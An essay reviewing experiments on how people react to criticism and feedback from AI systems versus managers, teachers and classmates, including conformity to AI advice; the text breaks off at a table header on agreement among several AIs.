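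In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, 128 people imagined working in a call centre and then learned that their performance was below the department's average. Those who heard this from an AI system had a stronger desire to improve than those who heard it from a sales manager (5.49 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Wang and colleagues adapted the scenario from a field experiment by Tong and colleagues, *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021).

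In the other three experiments, participants did some work before receiving criticism. The objective tasks included forecasting sales and working out a plan, and the subjective ones included settling a conflict between colleagues and handling an emergency. Everyone learned that they ranked in roughly the bottom fifth. The table shows how much they then wanted to improve.

| Experiment | Objective task, AI | Objective task, human | Subjective task, AI | Subjective task, human |
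|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for new employees | 5.71 | 4.60 | 5.63 | 6.13 |
| Skills competition | 5.60 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Management assessment | 6.19 | 5.09 | 5.95 | 6.43 |

On objective tasks, AI criticism was more motivating than human criticism by over a point in each experiment. On subjective tasks, human criticism was more motivating by about half a point in two experiments. In the skills competition, the gap was 0.35 points, which could be due to chance.

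Much of this pattern comes from how people reacted to human critics. In the test for new employees and the management assessment, motivation after AI criticism hardly depended on the task. After human criticism, it was more than 1.3 points lower for objective tasks than for subjective ones. People in those two experiments seem to have been put off when a person judged their sales forecasts. They didn't particularly dismiss the AI's opinion on subjective matters. The skills competition was the only experiment in which AI criticism was much less motivating for subjective tasks than for objective ones.

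Wang and colleagues' subjective tasks tested how well people deal with other people, where a human judge has an obvious advantage. Their results therefore may not show that a human critic would motivate a writer more than an AI would, even though a story premise also has no right answer. A writer might well think that an AI trained on a vast amount of fiction is better than a classmate at recognising a familiar plot, and would then treat "derivative" more like an objective finding than a matter of taste.

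More motivation doesn't necessarily mean that people abandon fewer ideas. Wang and colleagues measured motivation with two questions, both about wanting to do better in future work. A student who badly wants to write better stories can drop a story that was criticized for that very reason.

Wang and colleagues explain their findings by what people blame for a bad result. On objective tasks, people blamed themselves more after AI criticism than after human criticism, and people who blamed themselves wanted to improve more. On subjective tasks, they blamed themselves more after human criticism.

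Whether self-blame helps probably depends on whether people blame their effort or their talent. A writer who thinks she rushed the ending can spend another week on it, while one who thinks she has no imagination may see no point in revising. Wang and colleagues leave this distinction to future research, but it could reconcile their results with Li and colleagues'. If people can't attribute an AI's criticism to a bad mood, as they can a manager's, they may be more likely to blame themselves, and so become both more eager to improve and less confident that they can.

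The management assessment was the most realistic of these experiments. Trained experimenters, posing as either a human specialist or an AI, scored people's actual answers and sent specific comments on their strengths and weaknesses through a chat site, though they gave everyone the same poor total score. The results were much the same as when people received only a ranking, so the pattern doesn't depend on the criticism being vague.

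Liu Shanshi, Pei Jialiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Research on performance incentive mechanisms of negative feedback under human-AI Interaction* that employees performed better after negative feedback from an AI than from a human leader. Employees were more likely to think the AI's feedback was meant to help them improve, and less likely to think it was meant to hurt. The AI's advantage was smaller over benevolent leaders than over authoritarian ones. Some of the apparent benefit of AI criticism may therefore come from comparing it with criticism from harsh bosses, and the benefit might shrink or disappear if the comparison were with a kind classmate.

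### Remembering criticism and accepting it

People often fail to learn from bad news, as the experiments with invented symbols showed. Turel (2025), in *To learn or not learn from AI?*, reports four preregistered experiments with 1,766 people. They remembered new insights better after negative feedback from an AI than after negative feedback from a human, while the source made no difference for positive feedback. But even when the criticism came from an AI, they still showed mnemic neglect, the tendency to forget information that threatens one's view of oneself.

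Better recall could make a writer more likely to revise her idea or to abandon it. She can fix the third letter if she remembers that it gives away the ending, but she has a reason to stop if she mainly remembers that the premise is common. Turel measured what people remembered but not what they did about it.

*For me or against me?*, which first appeared in 2024, is about whether people accept bad news. In two of its experiments, a total of 886 people imagined causing a car accident while speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. An AI system or a human resources manager then let them off, suspended them for three months or fired them. Participants who were fired thought the AI was fairer than the manager, and were therefore more willing to accept the decision. Perceived fairness made no such difference for those who were suspended or let off. Being fired is much harsher than being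 told that a story is predictable, so the AI's advantage might not extend to everyday criticism.

In a later summary for managers, Chao and Choi write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" bad news from an AI, and that the main risk is "not rebellion, but resignation" (meaning passive acceptance). This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their experiments measured how acceptable a decision seemed and gave nobody a chance to appeal. If they are right, a student may accept an AI's verdict on a story without question and then have little reason to show the story to a classmate, whose independent opinion could reveal that the AI was wrong.

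Chao and Choi also tested behaviour once. They had 218 students click on dots as they appeared on a screen, then told everyone that an AI or a research assistant had judged their practice round unsatisfactory. The students had to do five more rounds before a final one. The students thought the AI was fairer than the research assistant, and those who thought their judge was fairer scored higher in the final round.

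This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The students rated fairness after the final round, so those who did well may have given higher ratings to whoever had made them practise. They also couldn't refuse the extra rounds, so the experiment measured how well they performed when they had to continue, not whether they would have chosen to.

Participants in Wang and colleagues' study also thought AI criticism was fairer, but this perception did not explain the differences in their motivation. This result casts further doubt on the idea that fairness keeps people engaged.

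Before judging a decision to deny them a bonus, some of the 1,092 participants in Chao and Choi's experiment read a reminder that AI systems can learn human biases. Chao and Choi conclude that the reminder removed the AI's advantage in fairness. However, their statistical model compares each group with the average of all three groups, not directly with the manager group. The coefficients imply that the AI scored about 0.29 points above the manager on a seven-point scale without the reminder and about 0.16 points above with it. The reminder therefore seems to have roughly halved the gap, and even that reduction could be due to chance in a sample of this size. A warning that AI can be biased may help people question its criticism, but relying on a single sentence of warning under a chat window would be risky.

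Earlier studies of consumers found a different pattern. In the eleven studies in *Thumbs Up or Down*, people reacted less positively to good news, such as an acceptance, when it came from an algorithm instead of a person, but the source mattered less for bad news. Chao and Choi suggest that those consumers were hoping to gain something new, whereas their own participants risked losing something they had. An author might be in either position, since she has much less to lose when trying out a premise she thought of that morning than when she has spent a year on a novel.

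### When a manager hands the job to an AI

In most of these experiments, the company had put the AI in charge of assessment. Employees may react differently when a manager who is responsible for assessing them hands the task to an AI. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a review from their supervisor. Everyone read the same praise for meeting deadlines and the same request to pay more attention to discussions with colleagues. The researchers varied only how the supervisor had supposedly produced the review.

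| How the supervisor produced the review | Willingness to correct the mistake | Willingness to ask the supervisor for help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 | 5.31 |
| Wrote it, then polished it with AI | 5.56 | 4.82 |
| Had AI write it, then checked it | 5.18 | 4.57 |
| Had AI write it and changed nothing | 4.43 | 3.43 |

The gap of 1.59 points between the first and last rows of the middle column is large for a scale from 1 to 7. Marót and colleagues warn that it may be larger than it would be at work, because the description made the use of AI so obvious. Only 64% of participants correctly identified how the supervisor had produced the review, but the differences were generally larger among those who did.

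Much of the effect may come from annoyance with the supervisor. A supervisor who forwards an AI's text unchanged seems not to care, and an employee might resent that even if she respects the AI's judgement. A student who consults an AI assistant herself has no such grievance. Her situation would be closer to the experiment's if she had asked a friend to read her story and the friend had pasted in an AI's reply.

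Participants who were less willing to correct a mistake might also carry on as before, which would lower uptake of the feedback without increasing abandonment of ideas. They expected to dwell on the review about equally whether an AI or a manager had written it.

*Shame or Anger?* (2026) combined an imagined scenario with a survey of employees at nine Chinese companies. Criticism from a leader caused more shame, while criticism from an AI caused more anger. Shame was linked to constructive changes at work, such as taking on more responsibility. Anger was linked to defensive changes, such as avoiding challenging tasks, which might be closer to giving up. The survey can't show that the emotions caused these changes.

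That result doesn't fit easily with Li and colleagues' model, in which shame drives people away from work. If shame can also spur people to repair their reputation, sparing them shame doesn't always help them. A writer who starts avoiding difficult work may drop an ambitious premise for a safe one, even if she still writes every day.

### From managers to classmates

The human critics in these experiments were mostly people with some official authority, such as supervisors, human resources managers and the head of an assessment centre. Classmates have no say over pay or promotion and usually have less expertise than a manager, so their criticism should cause less shame and do less damage to confidence. AI criticism would therefore compare less favourably with a classmate's than with a manager's.

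Li and colleagues' figures from the coffee-area experiment allow a rough estimate of how much more AI criticism would raise intended withdrawal than a classmate's criticism would. If a classmate causes no more shame than an AI does, only the path through creative self-efficacy remains, and the difference would be 0.08 points on a five-point scale. If the classmate's lower credibility also doubled the gap in confidence, the difference would be 0.16 points. These average effects are small, but a few people could still react strongly.

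The calculation may overstate the difference, because classmates can cause a lot of shame. A student sees her classmates every week, and she may feel more humiliated if one of them criticises her story in front of the others than if a manager criticises her work in a private report. The calculation also doesn't measure how many people would drop a particular idea. Li and colleagues could have tested this by asking participants to pick their favourite suggestion for the coffee area before the verdict, then giving them ten paid minutes to develop or replace it.

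## Classroom experiments comparing feedback from AI, teachers and peers

Education researchers have compared AI feedback with feedback from classmates, which management researchers rarely do. They usually measure how students rate the feedback and how good their work is afterwards. The two measures often give different results, because students tend to rate feedback lower when they believe it came from an AI but still follow about as much of its advice.

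### The average result

Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) gathered 41 studies with 4,813 students in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* In the studies that tested students only once, after the feedback, those who got AI feedback did 0.25 standard deviations better than those who got human feedback. The 95% confidence interval ran from -0.11 to 0.60, so this difference could be chance. When the human feedback came from peers, the difference was 0.00, but the interval ran from -0.59 to 0.58, so either source could be better by more than half a standard deviation.

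Other studies tested students before and after the feedback. Students who got AI feedback improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than those who got teacher feedback, but by 0.82 less than those who got peer feedback. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, but they differ significantly from each other. They suggest that peer feedback worked best and teacher feedback worst. That would agree with the earlier meta-analysis, in which peer feedback had a larger effect than teacher feedback, though few studies support either result. Kaliisa and colleagues instead interpret the figures as an advantage for teachers over peers, even though positive numbers favour AI on their scale.

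These averages are weak evidence about modern AI assistants. Of the 41 studies Kaliisa and colleagues found in their January 2024 search, only five used generative AI. Twenty used rule-based programs such as Grammarly, and a grammar checker can't tell a student that her premise is derivative.

Few of the studies measured students' confidence. In one that did, by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus (2023), students' belief in their own ability was 0.41 standard deviations higher after AI feedback than after peer feedback, though the interval around that estimate just included zero. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they compared an AI with a manager, but they told every participant that the work was poor.

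### When students have to guess the author

Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, separated the effect of who wrote the feedback from the effect of who readers thought had written it. They started with the learning goal that pupils in a mathematics lesson should recognise a right-angled triangle and understand Pythagoras' theorem. It contained three deliberate mistakes, such as putting two goals in one sentence. Ten experts and ten students each wrote feedback on it, and GPT-4 produced ten more messages from the same instructions. Each of 273 trainee teachers in Germany then read one of the 30 messages, guessed who had written it, rated it and rewrote the goal.

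The trainees recognised AI feedback 36% of the time, only slightly more than the 33% expected from picking at random among the three options. The table shows how useful they found the messages, on a scale from 1 to 10, and how many of the suggestions they carried out.

| Author | Usefulness, by actual author | Usefulness, by supposed author | Uptake, by actual author |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.52 | 5.87 | 52% |
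| Expert | 7.24 | 7.91 | 45% |
| Fellow student | 5.98 | 7.00 | 42% |

Trainees gave the highest average rating to messages the AI actually wrote and the lowest to messages they thought an AI wrote. They may have marked a message down because they thought it came from an AI, or found it unhelpful and concluded that an AI wrote it.

Jacobsen and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by looking only at the 85 trainees who had received AI feedback. Those who thought a fellow student had written it found it 1.22 points more useful than those who recognised it as AI feedback, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in quality between the ten messages. But two people can react differently to the same message, and the one who dislikes it may be more likely to suspect that an AI wrote it.

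Once the researchers allowed for the quality of the message, how much of the feedback trainees acted on didn't depend significantly on who wrote it, whether they had guessed the author correctly, or how they rated it. Trainees carried out more of the suggestions in better messages. The AI also pointed out more mistakes, 2.3 per message compared with the students' 1.2. As a result, trainees with AI feedback made an average of 1.2 of the suggested changes, compared with 0.5 for those with student feedback.

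This experiment can't show people abandoning their own ideas, because the researchers supplied the learning goal and told trainees to carry out the feedback rather than pursue their own idea of a good goal. Even trainees who thought the criticism was wrong were supposed to follow it. Trainees still left about half of the suggestions undone. The researchers also excluded 13 cases with missing or invalid answers, such as an unchanged goal, from their analysis of uptake, which removed some of the trainees who came closest to ignoring the feedback.

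### When students revise their own work

In *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, 2025), 90 students at the University of Zurich wrote a graded assignment about a fictitious school evaluation. A week later, each received feedback from a teacher, a fellow student or GPT-4, without knowing which, and then revised the assignment. All three sources used the same criteria. Before receiving feedback, every student also commented on someone else's assignment, because giving feedback can itself improve a person's writing.

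Students found peer feedback easier to accept than teacher feedback (9.08 against 7.60 on a ten-point scale), while acceptance of AI feedback didn't differ clearly from either. They were also more willing to revise after peer feedback (8.39) than after AI feedback (7.55) or teacher feedback (7.37). Nobody knew who had written the feedback, so any real difference must come from the messages themselves. The gap between peer and AI feedback only just reached statistical significance, so the result needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a classmate's criticism might keep people working for reasons other than knowing who wrote it.

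The groups ranked differently on the quality of their revisions. Before revising, students averaged 2.56 out of 4 for their argument. The researchers estimated that a student starting at that average would score 3.04 after teacher feedback but 2.59 after AI feedback. For formal aspects such as correct references, the starting average was 4.16 out of 6, and the expected scores were 4.65 after peer feedback, 4.64 after teacher feedback and 4.17 after AI feedback. Students with AI feedback barely improved on either measure. The content of the assignments improved by similar amounts in all three groups.

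*Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (Er, Akçapınar and colleagues, 2024) found that students' scores on a programming task rose more after an instructor's feedback than after an AI's.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why AI feedback had the highest uptake in Germany but produced the least improvement in Zurich. The trainee teachers could fix three planted mistakes by rewriting one sentence, whereas the Zurich students had to strengthen a long argument, which is harder to criticise and to repair. Uptake also includes changes that don't help. Both teams used GPT-4, which is now well behind newer models, so results with a current assistant could differ.

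Weidlich and colleagues also asked students how much they enjoyed their studies. Students who enjoyed them less than average were less willing to revise after AI feedback than after the other kinds, while those who enjoyed them more than average were more willing. AI criticism might therefore discourage the least committed students first. But the researchers tested many such combinations and found this pattern only in students' stated willingness to revise, not in the quality of their revisions.

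The course had 138 students, but the researchers analysed only those who completed both questionnaires, all of whom had handed in a revision. The results therefore exclude any student who abandoned the assignment because of the feedback.

### When a label names the author

An AI's perceived authority can sway students only if they believe the criticism comes from an AI, as they can in experiments that label its source. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 American college students read a feedback message that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human instructor. Students who saw the human label found the message more useful and easier to act on. The researchers attributed this to students' belief that the instructor had invested more in them, since opinions of the AI's competence didn't explain the difference. However, the label had no significant effect on how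 much students engaged with the revision.

The label also did not significantly change how judged the students felt. This is surprising because, in the workplace experiments, a manager's criticism caused more shame than an AI's. A stranger's comments on an online exercise may matter too little to cause shame.

Labelling feedback as AI or human doesn't always change how students rate it. *Quality counts?* found no bias for or against AI among 173 university students, who preferred feedback with worked examples to feedback without them. In an older experiment that Morris and Maes discuss, Lipnevich and Smith (2008) attributed identical comments on essays to an instructor or a computer. Students thought the comments were more accurate when they were attributed to the instructor, but detailed comments improved their essays under either label.

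Morris and Maes found almost the reverse in an experiment with people learning to make pictures with code. Labelling the comments as human or AI made no significant difference to how helpful learners found them, but it may have affected how long the learners worked. Those who believed that a human teaching assistant had replied spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial. Those who had the same one-minute wait but knew that an AI had replied spent 741 seconds.

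That difference of 0.61 standard deviations would be significant by the usual test, but it was not by the stricter one that Morris and Maes had chosen in advance because they were comparing five measures of behaviour. In an earlier pilot with 25 people, which did not control for the delay, they reported effects of 0.88 to 1.56 standard deviations.

The 46% who didn't believe the label saying their feedback came from a human wrote simpler programs than people openly given AI feedback. They were also less interested in the task and paid less attention to the comments, with 26% saying they had skimmed them, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that people who detect a false claim of human attention lose more motivation than people who never expected human attention.

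Most of the apparent increase in working time from the human label disappears when we count everyone who received it. The reported effect sizes imply that people who didn't believe the label spent about 500 seconds on each part. Including them gives an average of roughly 745 seconds for everyone given the human label, almost exactly the same as for the comparable AI group.

Learners may have believed the label partly because they enjoyed the tutorial. Morris and Maes waited until the end to ask whether they believed it, and by then those who had enjoyed the tutorial may have been more willing to think that a person had helped them. The believers and disbelievers had similar coding experience and attitudes to AI at the start, but they may still have differed in traits such as patience or curiosity.

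Morris and Maes also found that learners felt equally watched and judged whichever label they saw. This finding and the experiment on perceived investment are some evidence that students aren't much less afraid of an AI's disapproval than of a human's, at least when the human is a stranger online. The evidence is weaker for classmates whom a student sees every week.

### Help without criticism

People who show an idea to an AI assistant usually get help along with criticism. The assistant might suggest a new ending for the lighthouse story, or write one. If people later drop the idea, the help may be the reason, rather than the criticism. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short period of AI help makes people give up more easily once the help ends.

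Three online experiments included 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group could consult an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, leaving everyone to do the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and neither wrong answers nor skipping affected their pay. The other two experiments were similar, and the table shows the results for the final three questions in each.

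| Experiment | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, without AI help | Solved, after AI help | Solved, without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI help could solve enough problems by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI help and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who struggled with fractions.

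The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The difference in skipping shrank to three percentage points, which could easily be chance. It was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%. But people chose how to use the AI, and someone who wants to finish quickly may both ask for answers and skip problems. Both groups had skipped similar shares of the three easy problems at the start, although that is weak evidence about who gives up on hard ones.

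In the reading experiment, the difference in skipping was statistically significant, and there was no obvious imbalance in who was excluded. In this experiment, Liu and colleagues also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the passage that quickly.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who rely on them never find out what they can do alone. If so, a writer might drop her story after a session with an AI, even if it praised the idea, because the next chapter now feels like too much work.

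This is a serious alternative explanation for any survey finding that people who use AI assistants abandon more ideas. It is less of a problem for label experiments, because everyone in them gets equivalent help. The experiments that withdrew AI help compared it with no help, so a classmate who handed over answers might have had the same effect. An unrewarded fraction problem from a researcher is also much easier to drop than a story one has invented. And a writer can usually go back to the assistant when stuck, whereas these participants lost it without warning.

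### Stopping, complying and ignoring

Students can respond to AI criticism by giving up, complying or ignoring it, and these experiments provide the least evidence about giving up. The closest any participant came was skipping a fraction problem, and there the AI hadn't criticised anyone's ideas. The other participants had an assignment to hand in or a paid session to finish. A student who thought her assignment's premise was hopeless would probably have improved the references and submitted it anyway.

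We know more about compliance. The trainee teachers followed about half of the AI's suggestions, and the quality of the advice mattered more than who they thought had given it. That is reassuring if the concern is that people blindly obey AI. But complying can also destroy an idea. If an assistant tells the student to replace the misdirected letters with a murder and she does, very little of her original story remains. Researchers who count the suggestions she followed would still record her as a diligent reviser, with 100% uptake.

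Better AI advice doesn't necessarily lead to better revisions either. Farrokhnia and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, randomly assigned 70 graduate students to receive feedback on their argumentative essays from a teacher or an AI. Some of the AI feedback came from a prompt that made the model reason step by step, and the researchers rated this feedback higher than the teachers'. Yet the students' essays improved by similar amounts after either kind of feedback. This result doesn't show the loss of effort that the title suggests.

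Ignoring AI criticism seems very common in schools. In *Feedback from generative AI*, Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025) examined records from 14,236 students in grades 1 to 12 whose teachers had set them writing tasks on a commercial platform. About half of the students didn't change a single character of their text after receiving AI feedback. The share was similar across age groups, tasks and kinds of feedback. The study didn't compare AI feedback with feedback from teachers or classmates, so students might have ignored a person just as often. It's also impossible to tell from an unchanged text whether the student disagreed with the criticism, never read it or was too discouraged to continue.

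Those students were doing assigned work, and many may never have wanted an opinion on their writing. The student with the lighthouse story chose her own premise and asked for the assistant's honest opinion. She is much more likely to read the answer and take it seriously, so both useful advice and a mistaken verdict are more likely to influence her.

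## Experiments on whether people yield to AI as an authority

The student with the lighthouse story can take an AI's criticism seriously and still treat it as one opinion among several. Psychologists usually test whether people see a source as an authority by attributing a wrong or arbitrary answer to it and counting how many people adopt that answer. Participants in these experiments rarely have an idea of their own to abandon, but some start with a correct answer and drop it because a machine disagrees, which is a small-scale version of dropping a good idea.

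### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

Researchers had conflicting evidence about the authority of machines long before chatbots. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes a 1998 experiment in which people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system", an early kind of AI, than from a person. In a follow-up, people kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes. Other experiments found the opposite. People who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's, and people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake relied more on human judgement.

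Perhaps people trust machines with some tasks and other people with the rest. Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *Social influences in the digital era*. In one, 156 people saw pictures of 138 to 288 white dots for seven seconds each, too briefly to count them. They guessed the number of dots, then saw the pictures again with two estimates, one supposedly from an AI and one from a person. One estimate was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low. The researchers varied which source gave the high estimate, so neither deserved more trust.

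People's new guesses were closer to the AI's estimates than to the person's. The average distance was 26% of the guess for the AI and 31% for the person, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. When asked which source was more accurate, 121 of the 156 people chose the AI. Some of the AI's influence lasted into a final round in which no estimates were shown. People who had seen the AI overestimate guessed 35 dots higher in that round than they had at the start, compared with 16 dots higher for people who had seen it underestimate. This fits with people having accepted the AI's view rather than just going along with it.

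In the other experiment, 102 people looked at pictures from Dixit, a card game with dreamlike illustrations. Each picture came with two words that might describe it, such as "serenity" and "freedom", one supposedly from an AI and the other from a person. Participants marked on an 11-point scale which word fitted better. They slightly preferred the word attributed to a person, with an average answer about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale.

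An AI's opinion on matters of taste may still influence people who consult it alone. The participants in this study saw a human opinion beside the AI's. Riva and colleagues mention another study in which people conformed to robots on a similar picture task, with no human offering a rival answer. They also warn that their results, which they collected before ChatGPT existed, may not last as AI improves.

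*The Type of Task Matters* reports a similar pattern across more tasks. Its 245 participants conformed more to an AI when counting dots and answering some knowledge questions, and more to humans when making moral judgements, forming opinions and judging aesthetic quality. But how objective they thought a task was didn't consistently predict whom they followed, so objectivity may not explain the pattern.

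Judging a story premise is most like the aesthetic task, which suggests that a classmate's opinion would sway the student more than an AI's, unless she takes "derivative" as a statement of fact.

### Dropping a correct answer

It makes sense to accept help with a task nobody can do alone, such as counting 200 dots in seven seconds. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) instead used image-sorting tasks that people can do perfectly on their own. Across four studies with 1,445 online workers, substantial percentages still followed wrong recommendations from an AI.

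The conference paper *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023) reports three studies in which 1,085 workers followed clearly wrong algorithmic advice in between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks. They were also more likely to follow it than identical advice from humans. This is some of the most direct evidence that a machine can have more authority than a person, even when the machine is clearly wrong.

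Informational influence can't easily explain this, since the workers could see the right answer for themselves. Liel and Zalmanson propose normative influence instead. In the 2025 studies, workers' discomfort at disagreeing with the AI accounted for part of the effect. The researchers attribute this discomfort to the legitimacy that algorithms have in workplaces and society.

That discomfort may be partly specific to paid online work. A worker may suspect that whoever is paying her also supplied the AI, and that contradicting it could cost her money. A student using an assistant on her own laptop doesn't have that worry. Some workers may also have accepted the recommendations just to finish sooner.

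Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. If the same is true of people developing their own ideas, they would be most likely to abandon new ones, which they often show to an assistant because they have not yet put much work into them.

### Obeying a rule that costs money

Authority can also mean that people obey someone whether or not they think that person knows better. *AI versus humans as authority figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested this with a rule that had no obvious purpose. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus sign, which happened after 12 seconds. Obeying therefore cost at least $1.20, while breaking the rule cost nothing and harmed nobody.

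About half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest read that another user of the same research platform had chosen it. In the ChatGPT group, 64.27% followed the rule, compared with 63.88% in the other group, although the researchers had predicted that more people would obey the human. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points in the human's favour to 6 points in ChatGPT's, so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

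Participants might have been obeying the researchers, who put the rule on the screen in both conditions. In similar earlier experiments, where the experimenters set the rule, between 51% and 65% of people complied. The named author of the rule may have mattered very little. A group that read the rule with no named author would have helped to show whether attributing it to ChatGPT affected compliance.

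Feeling close to the rule-setter mattered more than whether it was human. On an 11-point scale, participants rated their closeness to other platform users at 5.7 on average and to ChatGPT at 3.9. Those who felt closer to their rule-setter said they would follow the rule under more circumstances. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that an assistant gains authority as people get used to confiding in it.

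Suri and colleagues measured obedience to an instruction, but criticism of an idea usually isn't an instruction. An assistant that calls a premise derivative leaves the writer to decide whether to drop it. The coins result is most relevant to assistants that tell people to drop an idea, and it suggests that people would obey such an instruction about as readily as one from a human stranger.

### Agreeing aloud and agreeing in private

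People can say they agree with a critic while privately keeping their own opinion. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared spoken with written answers to 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some of the 165 participants, all in Russia, answered without outside influence as a baseline. The others heard answers that, in 12 of the dilemmas, went against what most people thought was right.

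One group heard those answers from people on a video call. Six actors pretended to be fellow participants and always agreed with one another, and the real participant spoke after four of them. The other two groups heard a robotic voice that they believed belonged to an AI. The voice gave one of these groups only its answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. Everyone answered aloud and then filled in an individual form.

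On the scale Venerina and colleagues used, lower scores meant more conformity. The group that heard only the AI's answers scored 1.56, and the group that heard the human majority scored 1.12, a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. When the AI gave reasons, the score was 1.23, which did not differ significantly from the human majority's, so a single artificial voice with a short argument had about as much influence as a unanimous group of people.

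In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the form, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People seem to have agreed with the human majority largely without believing it, whereas those who agreed with the AI mostly believed what they said. If the conformity scores reflect what people said aloud, the AI that gave reasons probably changed more minds than the human majority did.

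We can learn little from the 0.8%, because people who heard only the AI's answers mostly kept their own opinions and so had nothing to hide. The 2.6% is more informative, because people in that group did move towards the AI's answers. One participant explained in an interview why an AI creates less pressure: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

The groups differed in several ways, so it is hard to attribute the contrast to AI alone. Six people create more social pressure than one voice, and a single person on the call might have produced far less insincere agreement. The actors also gave no reasons, and some participants might have sincerely agreed with them too if they had. A fairer comparison would use one person and one AI, with both giving the same reasons in some conditions and none in others.

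Liel and Zalmanson's results also suggest that an AI, like a person, can pressure people into going along with an answer they don't believe, at least when the AI seems to have an employer behind it. The workers they studied felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI, and some followed it even though the correct answer was in front of them. It is hard to believe that all of them thought a plainly wrong label was right.

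Still, the results from the moral dilemmas support the earlier suggestion that a student who gives in to an AI's criticism has probably changed her mind, unlike one who only goes along with her classmates outwardly. The version of the AI that gave reasons is also closer to what she would meet in practice, since assistants nearly always explain their judgments.

In the research on learning from failure, explanations helped people use bad news to improve, but in the moral dilemmas, a sentence or two of reasoning made people more willing to accept answers that most people reject. A plausible explanation for a negative verdict could therefore make an author more likely to drop a good idea, unless it also gives her something to fix.

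### Harsh marks that teachers leave alone

A student who doubts an AI's verdict might ask a teacher to check it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers correct unfair marks less often when they think the marks came from an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's five answers to an exercise, each labelled right or wrong. Every teacher also saw a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, then gave their own.

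In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The table shows how far, on average, teachers' own marks were from the fair mark.

| Proposed mark | After a colleague's mark | After an AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

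Teachers corrected slightly more than half of the three-point error when a colleague had been too harsh, and slightly less than half when an AI had. Whether the mark was labelled as a colleague's or an AI's made no significant difference to how they corrected lenient marks, but this estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out an effect in either direction as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed harsh and lenient marks together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between the two.

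The paper reports that the AI label made the error 22% larger in the harsh case, based on an estimate of 0.30 points that adjusts for teachers' characteristics and region. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Because the researchers assigned labels at random, adjusting shouldn't change the answer much, so I would trust the range from 14% to 22% more than either number alone.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and lenient versions, which doesn't fit this explanation well. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying a mark they had already chosen. Teachers were sceptical of AI marking in general, with their willingness to let AI mark work averaging about -1 on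 a scale from -5 to 5, but this evidently didn't guarantee that they would doubt a particular AI mark.

If writers react as these teachers did, they will find unfair criticism harder to dismiss when it comes from an AI than from a colleague, but unfair praise from an AI will be no more persuasive than a colleague's. However, the teachers were marking a pupil's work and lost nothing by leaving the mark low, while a writer has a strong motive to find the mistake in a harsh verdict on her own story. The result applies more directly to a teacher she asks for a second opinion. If she shows him the AI's verdict first, he may be too slow to overrule it.

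### When several AIs agree

Tsuchiya and Baba studied how people respond when several AIs all disagree with them. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They recorded an answer, read predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

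The table shows how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI, or most of the AIs, disagreed.

| Prediction | One AI, wrong | Three AIs, all wrong | Three AIs, two wrong |
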